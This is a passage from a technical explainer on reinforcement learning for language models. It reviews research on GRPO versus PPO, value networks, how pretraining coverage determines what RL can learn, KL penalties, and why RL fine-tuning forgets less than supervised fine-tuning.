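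GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clip but drops the value network. This saves a lot of memory, because PPO for human preferences may have to hold four models at once: the policy, a frozen copy for the KL penalty, the reward model and the value network. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO with four answers per prompt also beat every method in the table above, with win rates of 77.9%, 43.7% and 64.1%, but it had to generate more text for each prompt.

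Because GRPO has no value network, it assigns credit as crudely as REINFORCE does, giving every token in an answer the same advantage. Dropping the value network also creates a new dependence on the starting model, because when all the answers in a group are wrong, their rewards all equal the mean and the group contributes nothing. An untrained model writing random tokens would produce almost only such groups, so GRPO is practical only for a model that already succeeds some of the time.

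*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that a group average generally cannot replace a value network in standard reinforcement learning. It also points out that PPO and even REINFORCE work unexpectedly well on language models, so GRPO's baseline cannot fully explain why reinforcement learning succeeds on these models.

### PPO with and without pretraining

Ahmadian and colleagues did not train a randomly initialized model for comparison, so their results cannot show how much of the difference comes from pretraining. Two other studies ran PPO on both pretrained and randomly initialized models.

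Carta and colleagues, who found that pretrained Flan-T5 learned far faster than a blank version, also used PPO to train a much smaller blank agent that received the grid as numbers instead of sentences. Its success rate reached almost 0.4, while the blank Flan-T5 stayed below 0.2. The blank Flan-T5 seems to have been held back by having to learn to read as well as learn the task.

Further tests examined why the pretrained agent learned so quickly. In one, Carta and colleagues varied the number of available commands in a navigation task from three to nine, but only three were ever useful. The extras included "sleep" and "think". The pretrained agent learned equally fast with any number of commands, while the other agents learned more slowly as the list grew. The researchers suggest that the language model rules out useless commands early in training. In another test, increasing the number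 of irrelevant objects in the room from 4 to 16 cut the success rate of the small numerical agent by 38% and that of the pretrained agent by only 14%. Both tests used two random seeds, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction of the results fits the idea that a pretrained policy has fewer plausible actions to explore.

The improvement from PPO was partly tied to particular words. When the researchers replaced the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", the trained agent's success rate fell by 87%, to 0.12. This was still better than the 0.01 for Flan-T5 without the training. When they translated everything into French, the agent succeeded on a simple navigation task only 2% of the time, compared with 30% for random actions, even though Flan-T5 had seen French in pretraining.

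Martin, Quispe and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had to write whole questions. The agent sees a picture and an answer, such as a photograph of a cat and the word "black", and has to ask a question with that answer. A separate program then answers the question from the picture, and the agent earns a reward at the end if the answer is right or, in the harder task, close to the top of the program's list. The easier task, CLEVR, uses computer-generated shapes and a vocabulary of 86 words. The harder one, VQAv2, uses photographs and 14,810 words. The scores give the share of questions that led to the intended answer:

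| Training | CLEVR | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO from random weights | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Supervised training only | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Supervised training, then PPO | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| PPO from random weights, with a word filter | 0.48 | 0.34 |

With a vocabulary of 86 words, PPO from random weights learned something, although its questions were jumbled lists of words. With nearly 15,000 words it learned practically nothing, and one of its questions just repeated the word "Amazing". After supervised training, PPO improved the agent on both tasks, but by only 0.03 on VQAv2. This "pretraining" used questions from the task's own dataset, so it was closer to supervised fine-tuning than to pretraining on general text. The agent that started from random weights also had only 100,000 attempts at VQAv2, and it might have done better with many more.

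The last row of the table comes closest to isolating what a prior does for PPO. In this version, called TrufLL, the agent still began with random weights, but at each step it could choose only from words to which a separate language model gave a high enough probability. For VQAv2, that model was GPT-2 with 100 sample questions in its prompt, and the cutoff was 0.75%. The filter alone raised the score from 0.01 to 0.34, so a large part of the blank agent's trouble was the number of words it had to choose from.

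The agent did not learn the language from the filter, however. Martin and colleagues also trained a version that was meant to work without the filter afterwards, using a filter model trained on the task's questions. Without the filter, it scored 0.07 on VQAv2, compared with 0.35 when the filter stayed on. Pretraining, by contrast, stores knowledge of the language in the policy's own weights.

Nearly all of the computation used to train the largest version of InstructGPT came before PPO. OpenAI used 3,640 petaflop/s-days to pretrain GPT-3, its base model. Supervised fine-tuning took another 4.9, and PPO took 60, or about 1.6% of the pretraining figure. PPO used a set of 31,000 prompts. The value network did not start from scratch either, because its weights came from the reward model. After supervised fine-tuning and PPO, OpenAI's labelers preferred the new model's answers to GPT-3's in 85%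 of comparisons.

OpenAI Five, by contrast, used 770 petaflop/s-days on a network with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Dota 2 and answering questions are too different for this comparison to measure the value of pretraining, but it does show how small a role PPO had in training InstructGPT. PPO's share of training is also specific to that 2022 model, and developers of later reasoning models have made reinforcement learning a much larger part of the process.

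### Why value networks are coming back

These results, which could suggest that the algorithm hardly matters once the starting model is good, come mainly from tasks with short answers. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* describes how tasks have since grown to dozens of turns and tens of thousands of tokens, often still with a single pass or fail at the end. An agent working at a command line may run fifty commands, of which three decide the outcome. Pretraining makes each command sensible, but the learning algorithm still has to identify which three mattered.

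*T1* (2026) first tried GRPO to train a command-line agent, then switched to PPO with a full-size value network. On the harder tasks, the answers in a group often all failed or all succeeded, so most groups provided no training signal and the few remaining ones dominated each update. GRPO also covers fewer tasks with the same number of rollouts. With groups of eight, 64 rollouts cover only eight tasks, while PPO can use them on 64 different tasks. According to *T1*, using the group average in place of a value network takes little compute for single answers but more as tasks get longer.

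*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared the two methods more systematically and found that neither is always better. At small compute budgets, PPO performs better, even after counting the compute used to train its value network. At large budgets, GRPO matches PPO with less computation, because averaging over enough rollouts removes the noise that a value network would otherwise reduce. The batch size GRPO needs to match PPO grows with the length and complexity of the task. In the command-line experiments, generating rollouts took about 80% of GRPO's estimated computing time, so a method that learns more from each rollout is attractive there.

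Other researchers doubt that a value network does this job well. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that its estimates are badly biased when tasks are long and rewards are rare, although it also criticizes GRPO for failing to separate critical actions from irrelevant ones. *ProAct* (2026) reports that noisy value estimates often make training unstable, and proposes a way to get less noisy estimates with less computation. On a long task, a value network has to learn from rare rewards which intermediate states are promising, much like an agent trained from scratch.

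Venkatraman and colleagues give the value network information that the policy does not receive, such as the correct answer. This does not bias the policy's training, because the extra information affects only the baseline and does not depend on the token the model is about to choose. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three kinds of reasoning task. Using an ordinary value network as the baseline worked better than using the group average on a mixture of logic puzzles, but slightly worse on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs. The value network with extra information did best on every task. Its advantage over the ordinary value network was largest in Sudoku, where the policy filled in one cell per turn and the value network was given the finished grid. Without that grid, the value network would have had to solve much of the puzzle to tell whether a move was good. The experiments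 used only two or three random seeds each.

Venkatraman and colleagues bring back the value network in these experiments but agree with Ahmadian and colleagues about λ, setting it to 1 throughout. They advise against a lower λ for language models because an inaccurate value network would then bias the policy. They also cite work from 2025 that uses one λ for training the value network and another for calculating the policy's advantages.

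The choice of algorithm therefore matters again when tasks are long and rollouts take a lot of compute. It is unclear whether a better starting model would reverse this, because *To Critic Or Not To Critic* used only one starting model in each of its language-model settings. A stronger model would succeed more often and leave fewer groups in which every answer fails, which would help GRPO. But developers also tend to give stronger models longer and harder tasks.

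## How often the starting model succeeds, and why that decides what can be learned

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail, so the starting model's success rate determines how much of a training run is useful. The pass@k formula gives these chances for 16 attempts at a problem:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 16 | Average attempts until the first success |
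|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0016% | 1,000,000 |
| 2% | 28% | 50 |
| 30% | 99.7% | 3.3 |

Suppose each training step samples 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems. At a 30% success rate, nearly every problem has at least one right answer to reinforce. At 2%, about 280 problems do. At one in a million, a right answer turns up about once every 60 steps.

A network with random weights succeeds far less often than that. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular 20-token answer is about 10⁻⁹⁴. Even if a billion billion such answers were acceptable, its chance of producing any of them would be only about 10⁻⁷⁶.

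Pretraining changes this by raising the probability of each token in the fixed answer. If each token has a probability of 0.5, the model produces the whole answer about once in a million attempts. At 0.82 per token the rate is about 2%, and at 0.94 it is about 29%. These values roughly match the three rows of the table, so a moderate improvement in next-token prediction can turn a starting model that almost never succeeds into a good one.

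Success can also be too common for GRPO. At a success rate of 98%, 72% of groups of 16 contain only correct answers, and those groups give no signal either.

An average success rate can hide problems that the model never solves, as in the earlier test with two problems. More sampling would not help with those, but the model may learn to solve some of them by training on easier ones.

### The coverage profile

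Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure of how well a pretrained model covers good responses. They call it the coverage profile:

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = Pr[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

Here π̂ is the pretrained model, and π is the distribution of responses it should cover, such as the one that produced its training text. The probability is over a random prompt x and a complete response y drawn from π. The profile is therefore the share of these responses that are at least N times as likely under π as under the model. Despite the name, a lower value means better coverage.

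Best-of-N sampling generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. When a checker marks each response right or wrong, the success rate of best-of-N is pass@N.

Chen and colleagues compare the profile with cross-entropy, the loss that pretraining minimizes. For complete responses, cross-entropy is the average of −log π̂(y | x). It equals the KL divergence from π to the model plus a constant that does not depend on the model. Suppose that every problem has exactly one right answer, so that this constant is zero, and compare two models:

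| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 on every problem | 0.9 on 80% of problems, one in a million on the rest |
| Cross-entropy | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Cov₁₆ | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cov₁₀₀ | 0 | 0.2 |
| Success with 16 attempts | 28% | 80% |
| Success with 200 attempts | 98% | 80% |

Model B has the lower cross-entropy and does better with 16 attempts, but model A does better with 200. Cross-entropy gives each model a single number, so it cannot capture this reversal, whereas the coverage profile depends on N and can rank the models differently as N changes. KL divergence is the average of log(π/π̂), while the coverage profile is the share of responses for which π/π̂ is at least N.

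A low KL divergence guarantees some coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that Cov_N is at most the KL divergence divided by log(N/e), but this bound can be very loose. The KL divergence of a complete response usually grows with the response's length. If the divergence is 10, the bound guarantees coverage of 90% of responses only when N is at least about e¹⁰¹.

In an experiment on a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence at the end of training was proportional to response length, while the coverage profile did not depend on length. KL divergence fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted pass@N about equally well at small N, but the coverage profile predicted it better at large N.

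Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. For reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. The profile is hard to use directly because nobody knows the exact probabilities of the distribution behind ordinary text.

### Why next-token prediction improves coverage

Next-token prediction training selects the model that gives the training text the highest total log-probability. If a model makes a training response N times less likely than the true data distribution does, that response lowers the model's total by log N relative to the true distribution's. A model that makes enough of the responses far too unlikely would therefore have a lower total than the true distribution, so training rules it out.

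Chen and colleagues turn this argument into a bound. For N of at least 8, the model with the highest likelihood satisfies, with high probability and up to a constant factor,

Cov_N ≲ C_fine / log N + C_coarse

Both C terms depend on how varied the class of possible models is, and generally shrink as the number of training examples grows. C_fine measures this variety at high precision, while C_coarse measures it at a precision of about log N, where many models count as the same. Neither term depends explicitly on the length of the response, so coverage can be good while cross-entropy is still poor.

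Suppose an event happens once in 1,000 cases and the training set has 500 cases. There is a 61% chance that the event never appears in the training set. If it doesn't appear, the best-fitting model gives it a probability of zero, so the KL divergence is infinite even though the model fails to cover only 0.1% of cases.

The theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the data distribution exactly and that training finds the model with the highest likelihood. Chen and colleagues separately analyse ordinary gradient descent for simplified models with fixed features. The coverage of models trained this way can get worse as responses get longer, but rescaling the gradients removes the problem.

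Covering the data well helps only if the data also contains good responses to the task the model will later face. For example, if the data distribution gives a right answer 10% of the time, a model that covers the data well also covers the right answers reasonably well.

### Can a better algorithm make up for a poor starting model?

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study how much a well-designed algorithm can compensate for poor coverage. They count the responses the algorithm generates separately from those it submits for a reward. The distinction matters when rewards are expensive, for instance when a person has to judge each response.

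The algorithm tries to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, π_ref. If π* is the best policy by this standard, the coverage coefficient is

C_cov = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over all prompts and responses

This is a stricter measure than the coverage profile, because a single neglected response can make it large.

Foster and colleagues show that learning from a poor starting model does not necessarily require more rewards. An earlier algorithm, XPO, deliberately looks for informative responses, and the number of rewards it needs depends mainly on the required accuracy and the number of features that describe a response. But researchers do not know how to run XPO efficiently.

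Generating responses is different. Foster and colleagues prove that, in their framework, any algorithm must either request rewards for a large share of all possible responses or generate at least about

min( C_cov, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2) )

responses, where d is the number of features and the largest reward is 1. Their proof uses a single prompt with one hidden response that earns a high reward. The starting model rarely produces it. An algorithm can search through possible settings of the policy until one makes the hidden response likely, but the time this takes grows exponentially with d. Otherwise it has to sample from the starting model about C_cov times until the response appears.

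The terms with β appear partly because the KL penalty limits how far the best policy can move from the starting model. With a maximum reward of 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy can make a response at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as it was under the starting model. A strong penalty shortens the search by excluding policies that depend on very rare responses.

Foster and colleagues also describe an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to this limit. It generates many pairs of responses from the starting model but requests rewards only for pairs that differ in a way it has not yet measured. It then estimates the reward and uses that estimate to filter further samples from the starting model. It generates more responses as C_cov grows, but the number of rewards it needs does not grow with C_cov. Online DPO, a common training method that learns from its current policy's responses,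 can need more rewards as coverage gets worse.

Exploring one token at a time can further reduce the computation needed. If the best policy makes each of 20 tokens ten times as likely as the starting model does, the ratio is 10 for each token but 10²⁰ for the whole response. Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm's computation can depend on the ratio per token if the algorithm can restart from partial responses and the best policy has a suitable token-by-token form. The 30-choice example showed a similar gain from starting partway through a task.

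These results apply to policies of the form

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ / β)

where the features φ are fixed and training changes only θ. This resembles training the last layer of a language model while freezing all the others. The theory also assumes that the best policy has this form and that the algorithm learns about the model only by sampling from it. The lower limit describes a worst case, with nothing to guide the search towards the hidden response. In real training, easier problems can provide such guidance, so a low success rate on a hard problem does not prove that the model can never learn it.

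### Reinforcement learning at different stages of pretraining

The theory does not determine how much pretraining a real model needs. To investigate this in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and then trained the copies with GRPO on mathematics problems. The reward depended on the final answer and its format, so this stage used no worked solutions.

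After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the model's score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, from about 2% to about 18% on a single attempt. The base model had eight worked examples in its prompt and the trained model had none, so the comparison did not favour the trained model. A common rule for compute-efficient training would give a model of this size about 20 billion tokens of pretraining, but after 10 billion, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

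The 18% figure comes only from runs that improved, because Bansal and colleagues do not report the others. For some copies saved between 4 and 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning helped with some random seeds and failed with others. This may be because a few early right answers could decide whether a model that rarely succeeds starts learning, but the researchers do not establish that cause. They also found that sampling more answers per problem did not change the final outcome.

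Reinforcement learning worked less well on MATH, a set of competition problems, where it fell behind supervised fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues tried two ways to improve the starting model:

- **A larger model.** They pretrained a model with 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens. It scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning, but it did not gain more from the training.
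- **More relevant text.** They kept the model at 1 billion parameters and added 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning. The gain from reinforcement learning became much larger, and the result matched supervised fine-tuning.

The larger model needed about four times as much pretraining computation as the original, while the extra text added only about 20%. Adding relevant text therefore made reinforcement learning more effective with far less additional computation than using a larger model. This comparison is based on how much each model improved during reinforcement learning, not on which had the highest final score.

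In both tests, models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. Developers can measure pass@k on a sample of problems, so it is a practical substitute for the coverage profile.

Supervised examples can provide coverage that a model's own attempts do not. Bansal and colleagues used a training set with an average of 23 worked solutions per problem. When they trained on all of them, supervised fine-tuning alone beat reinforcement learning on pass@8 and pass@32, even though reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model also raised both measures. With only one solution per problem, supervised fine-tuning lost that advantage.

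### Pretraining loss and chess puzzles

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess to study the same relationship over a wider range of pretraining. The models first learned to predict moves in human games. Supervised fine-tuning then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, GRPO trained them on puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution.

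A move consists of four tokens from a vocabulary of 81, so a random network would produce a given move about once in 43 million attempts. Even in this small language, the models need a prior before they can learn from rewards.

The researchers pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters. They then ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning on four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million. Their results fit the formula

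score = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

where L is the pretraining loss on unseen games, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the computation spent on reinforcement learning. C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the score at that reference amount, and g gives the improvement from each tenfold increase in C.

Models with a lower pretraining loss tended to score higher after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.93 at a reference amount of 10¹⁶ operations and −0.99 at 10²⁰. A correlation of −1 would mean that ranking the models from lowest to highest loss also ranked them from highest to lowest score. Models pretrained on more text also tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between the rate of improvement and the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Model size had a weaker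 effect.

For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of a fixed budget to give reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. Shen and colleagues found that starting reinforcement learning earlier did not make up for a weaker pretrained model when the budget was small.

The chess models shared an architecture and learned from the same kind of data, so a lower pretraining loss probably also meant better coverage. The close link with pretraining loss therefore does not necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues' warning about cross-entropy. The strong correlations are also for pass@1, whereas Chen and colleagues found the advantage of the coverage profile at large N. For pass@16, reinforcement learning gave the larger chess models little or no improvement, and additional pretraining often helped more.

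Shen and colleagues also found that, on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. A move with a probability just under 5% is rare, but 16 attempts would include it at least once about 56% of the time.

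The formula describes only the part of training before scores level off. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 14 copies of a 1-billion-parameter language model, saved after 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. All 14 came from a single pretraining run, so this is early support for the pattern outside chess.

Another chess study, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026), found that a model's test performance, hallucination rate and reasoning quality after supervised fine-tuning predicted its performance after reinforcement learning. Models fine-tuned to name the best move directly became the strongest players, but their written reasoning often did not match the move they chose. Models fine-tuned on sequences of several moves played about as well, and their reasoning matched their moves.

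### How pretraining data shapes the answers

A model can reach right answers in several styles, and reinforcement learning may favour only one. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mixtures of open mathematical data. Some of the data paired questions with solutions in recognizable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 each have their own style of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language, so the researchers could tell which dataset a model's answer resembled.

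During PPO training on GSM8K questions, each model quickly settled on one answer format. For one data mixture, a 150-million-parameter model initially gave 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. Within one pass through the questions, it switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format.

A rarer format can become dominant if its answers are right more often. Suppose answers in the common format are right 10% of the time and those in the rarer one 30%. With the proportions above, the rarer format would produce 58% of the right answers in these two formats, so it would receive most of the positive reinforcement. In most of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the format that became dominant was the most accurate one at the start.

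Two exceptions show that initial success rates do not fully determine which format training settles on. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model began with similar proportions of the formats, and its TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. Yet training settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and the final accuracy was lower. The 1-billion-parameter model, trained on a mixture of all three datasets, settled on ordinary language, although it had initially used that format least and had been most accurate in the TinyGSM format. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better at learning to solve problems in ordinary language.

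More pretraining on a useful format helped even when the rest of the data stayed the same. Among models pretrained on one, two, four or eight passes over TinyGSM, the one with eight passes gained the most from PPO and had the highest final score.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the 1-billion-parameter models on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, after PPO on GSM8K questions alone:

| Question-and-answer data in pretraining | Before PPO | After PPO |
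|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| TinyGSM and four passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6% | 12.6% |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% |
| All three datasets | 33.4% | 43.8% |

PPO on easy questions improved performance on harder ones, and the gain depended on the model's earlier training data. Models trained on OpenMathInstruct2, which includes problems similar to those in MATH, gained about 10 percentage points. The others gained 4 to 5 points, although the weakest model's score doubled.

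### Problems just beyond the model's reach

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled the pretraining data even more closely. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on artificial arithmetic word problems and measured difficulty by the number of operations in the solution. A program checked every step, so an answer counted as correct only if the reasoning was correct too.

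In one experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations when given 128 attempts, but almost never solved longer ones. Training with GRPO on the 11-to-14-operation problems improved pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The gains reached 42% when the training problems had the right difficulty, but disappeared when the training problems were much too hard. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, because the model could already solve nearly all of them with enough attempts.

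Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that the model usually fails on one attempt but sometimes solves in many. They also suggest reselecting the problems as the model improves. The model may then occasionally solve problems it couldn't solve before, which overcomes some of the starting model's limits.

Another experiment tested how much a model has to know about a subject before reinforcement learning. The problems shared the same underlying arithmetic but had different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The pretraining data included one setting at all levels of difficulty and the other only in very simple problems with two operations. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to it. At 1%, reinforcement learning worked even on problems with 20 operations.

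The experiment doesn't establish 1% as a general threshold, because 1% of the 10 billion pretraining tokens is still about 100 million tokens, and the two settings shared the same arithmetic. It does suggest that a model can learn to solve complex problems in a new setting through reinforcement learning if it already knows the basics of that setting.

Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, an intermediate stage that continues next-token prediction on data closer to the final task. They divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. On problems of that length, mid-training followed by a little reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1. On longer problems, a short period of mid-training with most of the computation spent on reinforcement learning worked better, and it beat reinforcement learning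 alone by 10.8%.

### Reasoning habits in Qwen and Llama

Differences in pretraining may explain why reinforcement learning works better on some well-known models than on others. Researchers had noticed that Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often improved much more than Meta's Llama models. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, traced this difference to four reasoning habits:

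- **Verification:** checking a result before relying on it.
- **Backtracking:** giving up an approach that is not working and trying another.
- **Setting subgoals:** dividing a problem into smaller steps.
- **Backward chaining:** starting from the desired result and working out what would lead to it.

Qwen already showed these habits before reinforcement learning, while Llama largely lacked them. A model that sometimes checks its work can earn more reward when it does, so training can make checking more common, but training cannot reinforce checking in a model that never does it.

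The comparison alone could not show that the habits caused the difference, because Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways. Gandhi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on a small number of examples that displayed the habits. Models that had lacked the habits then improved substantially with reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence because the experiment changed the starting model's behaviour while keeping the same base model. The habits that help may differ from task to task, and Gandhi and colleagues do not claim their list is complete.

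The origin of Qwen's habits is less clear. Zhao and colleagues note that Alibaba has not released the synthetic mathematics and code used in Qwen's pretraining, so outside researchers cannot trace the habits to particular data. Zhang and colleagues favour mid-training as an explanation. They cite a 2025 study in which Llama models mid-trained on structured reasoning data achieved results with reinforcement learning comparable to those of stronger Qwen models.

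## How far training moves the model from its starting point

Pretraining also affects how much a model has to change during reinforcement learning. If training ends with a policy that always gives one particular answer, its KL divergence from the starting policy is ln(1/p), where p is the starting policy's probability of giving that answer. For a 20-token answer, the divergence is 3.9 if the starting policy is a pretrained model that gave the answer 2% of the time, and 216 if it is a random network that chooses each token evenly from 50,000.

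KL divergence measures how much the model's behaviour has changed. Researchers can also compare the weights before and after training. The two measures can give different results, because changing a few weights can affect almost every answer.

### What a KL penalty allows

With the KL penalty that RLHF commonly uses, training maximizes, for each prompt,

J(π) = average of r(y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

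where π₀ is the starting model, r(y) is the reward for answer y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Both terms are averages over the policy's own answers, so they combine into one:

J(π) = −β · average of log [ π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The product in the denominator does not add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

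With this definition, the objective becomes

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π* itself. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the same result.

The best policy therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends only on the reward, then rescales the results. Take β = 0.2, with a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else. The factor is e⁵, or about 148, for the correct answer and 1 for the rest. If the correct answer starts at a probability of 0.01, its weight becomes 1.48, compared with 0.99 for all the wrong answers together, so its new probability is 1.48/2.47, or 0.60. If it starts at one in a million, it reaches only about 0.00015. The result depends heavily on β:

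| Starting probability | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.2 | Best policy, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.98 | nearly 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.60 | nearly 1 |
| One in a million | 0.0000027 | 0.00015 | 0.998 |

The policy in the first example stops at 0.60 because raising the probability further would add more penalty than reward. Always giving the correct answer would earn a reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.2 · ln 100, or 0.92, leaving 0.08. At a probability of 0.60, the average reward is 0.60 and the penalty is 0.42, leaving 0.18. Always giving the one-in-a-million answer would incur a penalty of 2.8, far more than the reward of 1.

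*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) interprets this kind of training as updating a belief. Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by a factor that expresses how strongly the evidence supports it. Here the starting model provides the prior, and exp(r/β) is the factor. The weaker the penalty, the more strongly the reward counts as evidence, and the larger the update can be. An answer with a prior probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Two correct answers with the same reward keep their relative frequency, so a model that used one method three times as often as another would continue to do so.

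The formula describes the best policy under the penalty, but training may never reach that policy if the correct answer is too rare to appear in the samples.

### Staying close without a penalty

As the KL penalty's weight β approaches zero, the optimal policy π* approaches the starting model with its wrong answers removed and its correct answers kept in the same proportions. Many recent runs on verifiable rewards use no KL penalty (β = 0). Every policy that always answers correctly then earns the same reward, however far it is from the starting model.

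A model can also stay close to its starting point without an explicit KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that PPO limits the change at each step, and that developers can stop a run once it reaches a chosen KL divergence. PPO's limit alone does not cap the total distance, since many small steps in one direction can add up. In practice, an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early. Gao and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that the penalty earned a higher score from the reward model at a given distance but did not improve the true reward.

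*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers the more general explanation that a model training on its own samples tends to find solutions near its starting point first. Suppose a question has two correct answers, one with a starting probability of 0.2 and the other with 0.001. In 1,000 attempts, the model gives the first answer about 200 times and the second about once, so reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of the first. If the model ends up always giving that answer, its KL divergence from the start is 1.6. A person writing examples for supervised fine-tuning might choose the second answer, and learning to always give that one requires a divergence of 6.9 for the same score.

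To test whether this matters for a model's other skills, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can in a simulator. Some copies learned through supervised fine-tuning and others through GRPO, with a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

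Because the settings of a training run affect how much a model learns and forgets, the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs that each method achieved. As the new skill improved, performance on the old tasks stayed almost unchanged with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from fine-tuning came with a sharp loss on the old tasks.

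Shenfeld and colleagues examined the cause in a much smaller experiment. They pretrained a three-layer network to recognize pictures of clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. For an even digit, any even number counted as correct, so the network could solve the task in many ways. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. (This KL divergence averages over the starting model's answers, rather than the trained model's as above.) In the language models, the same kind of relationship explained 71%.

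To test this explanation directly in the same experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's starting behaviour and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. In another test, fine-tuning on answers from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore seems to come from which answers the model learns, and reinforcement learning is one way to get answers close to what the model would already say.

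Lai and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, but attributed this to training on wrong answers, which makes mistakes less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation with a form of REINFORCE that gives wrong answers zero weight, so that only correct samples change the model. The model still stayed close to its starting policy, as it did with GRPO. This result supports the explanation that reinforcement learning forgets less because it trains on the model's own samples, at least on the tasks they tried.

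Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern on a different set of tasks. They trained copies of one model saved throughout pretraining and tested them on six benchmarks outside mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics lowered the scores by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points, whether the training set had one worked solution per problem or many. GRPO on mathematics left the scores essentially unchanged.

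The researchers also combined the two kinds of training by averaging an update from worked solutions with one from rewards at every step and applying the result. This model learned from solutions it had not written, yet it kept its general abilities about as well as the model trained by reinforcement learning alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the reward-based updates held it close to its starting behaviour. Their models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to much larger models or to the long training runs laboratories now use.

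A blank agent has no general abilities to protect. Staying close to its starting policy would mean continuing to act at random.

### How many weights change

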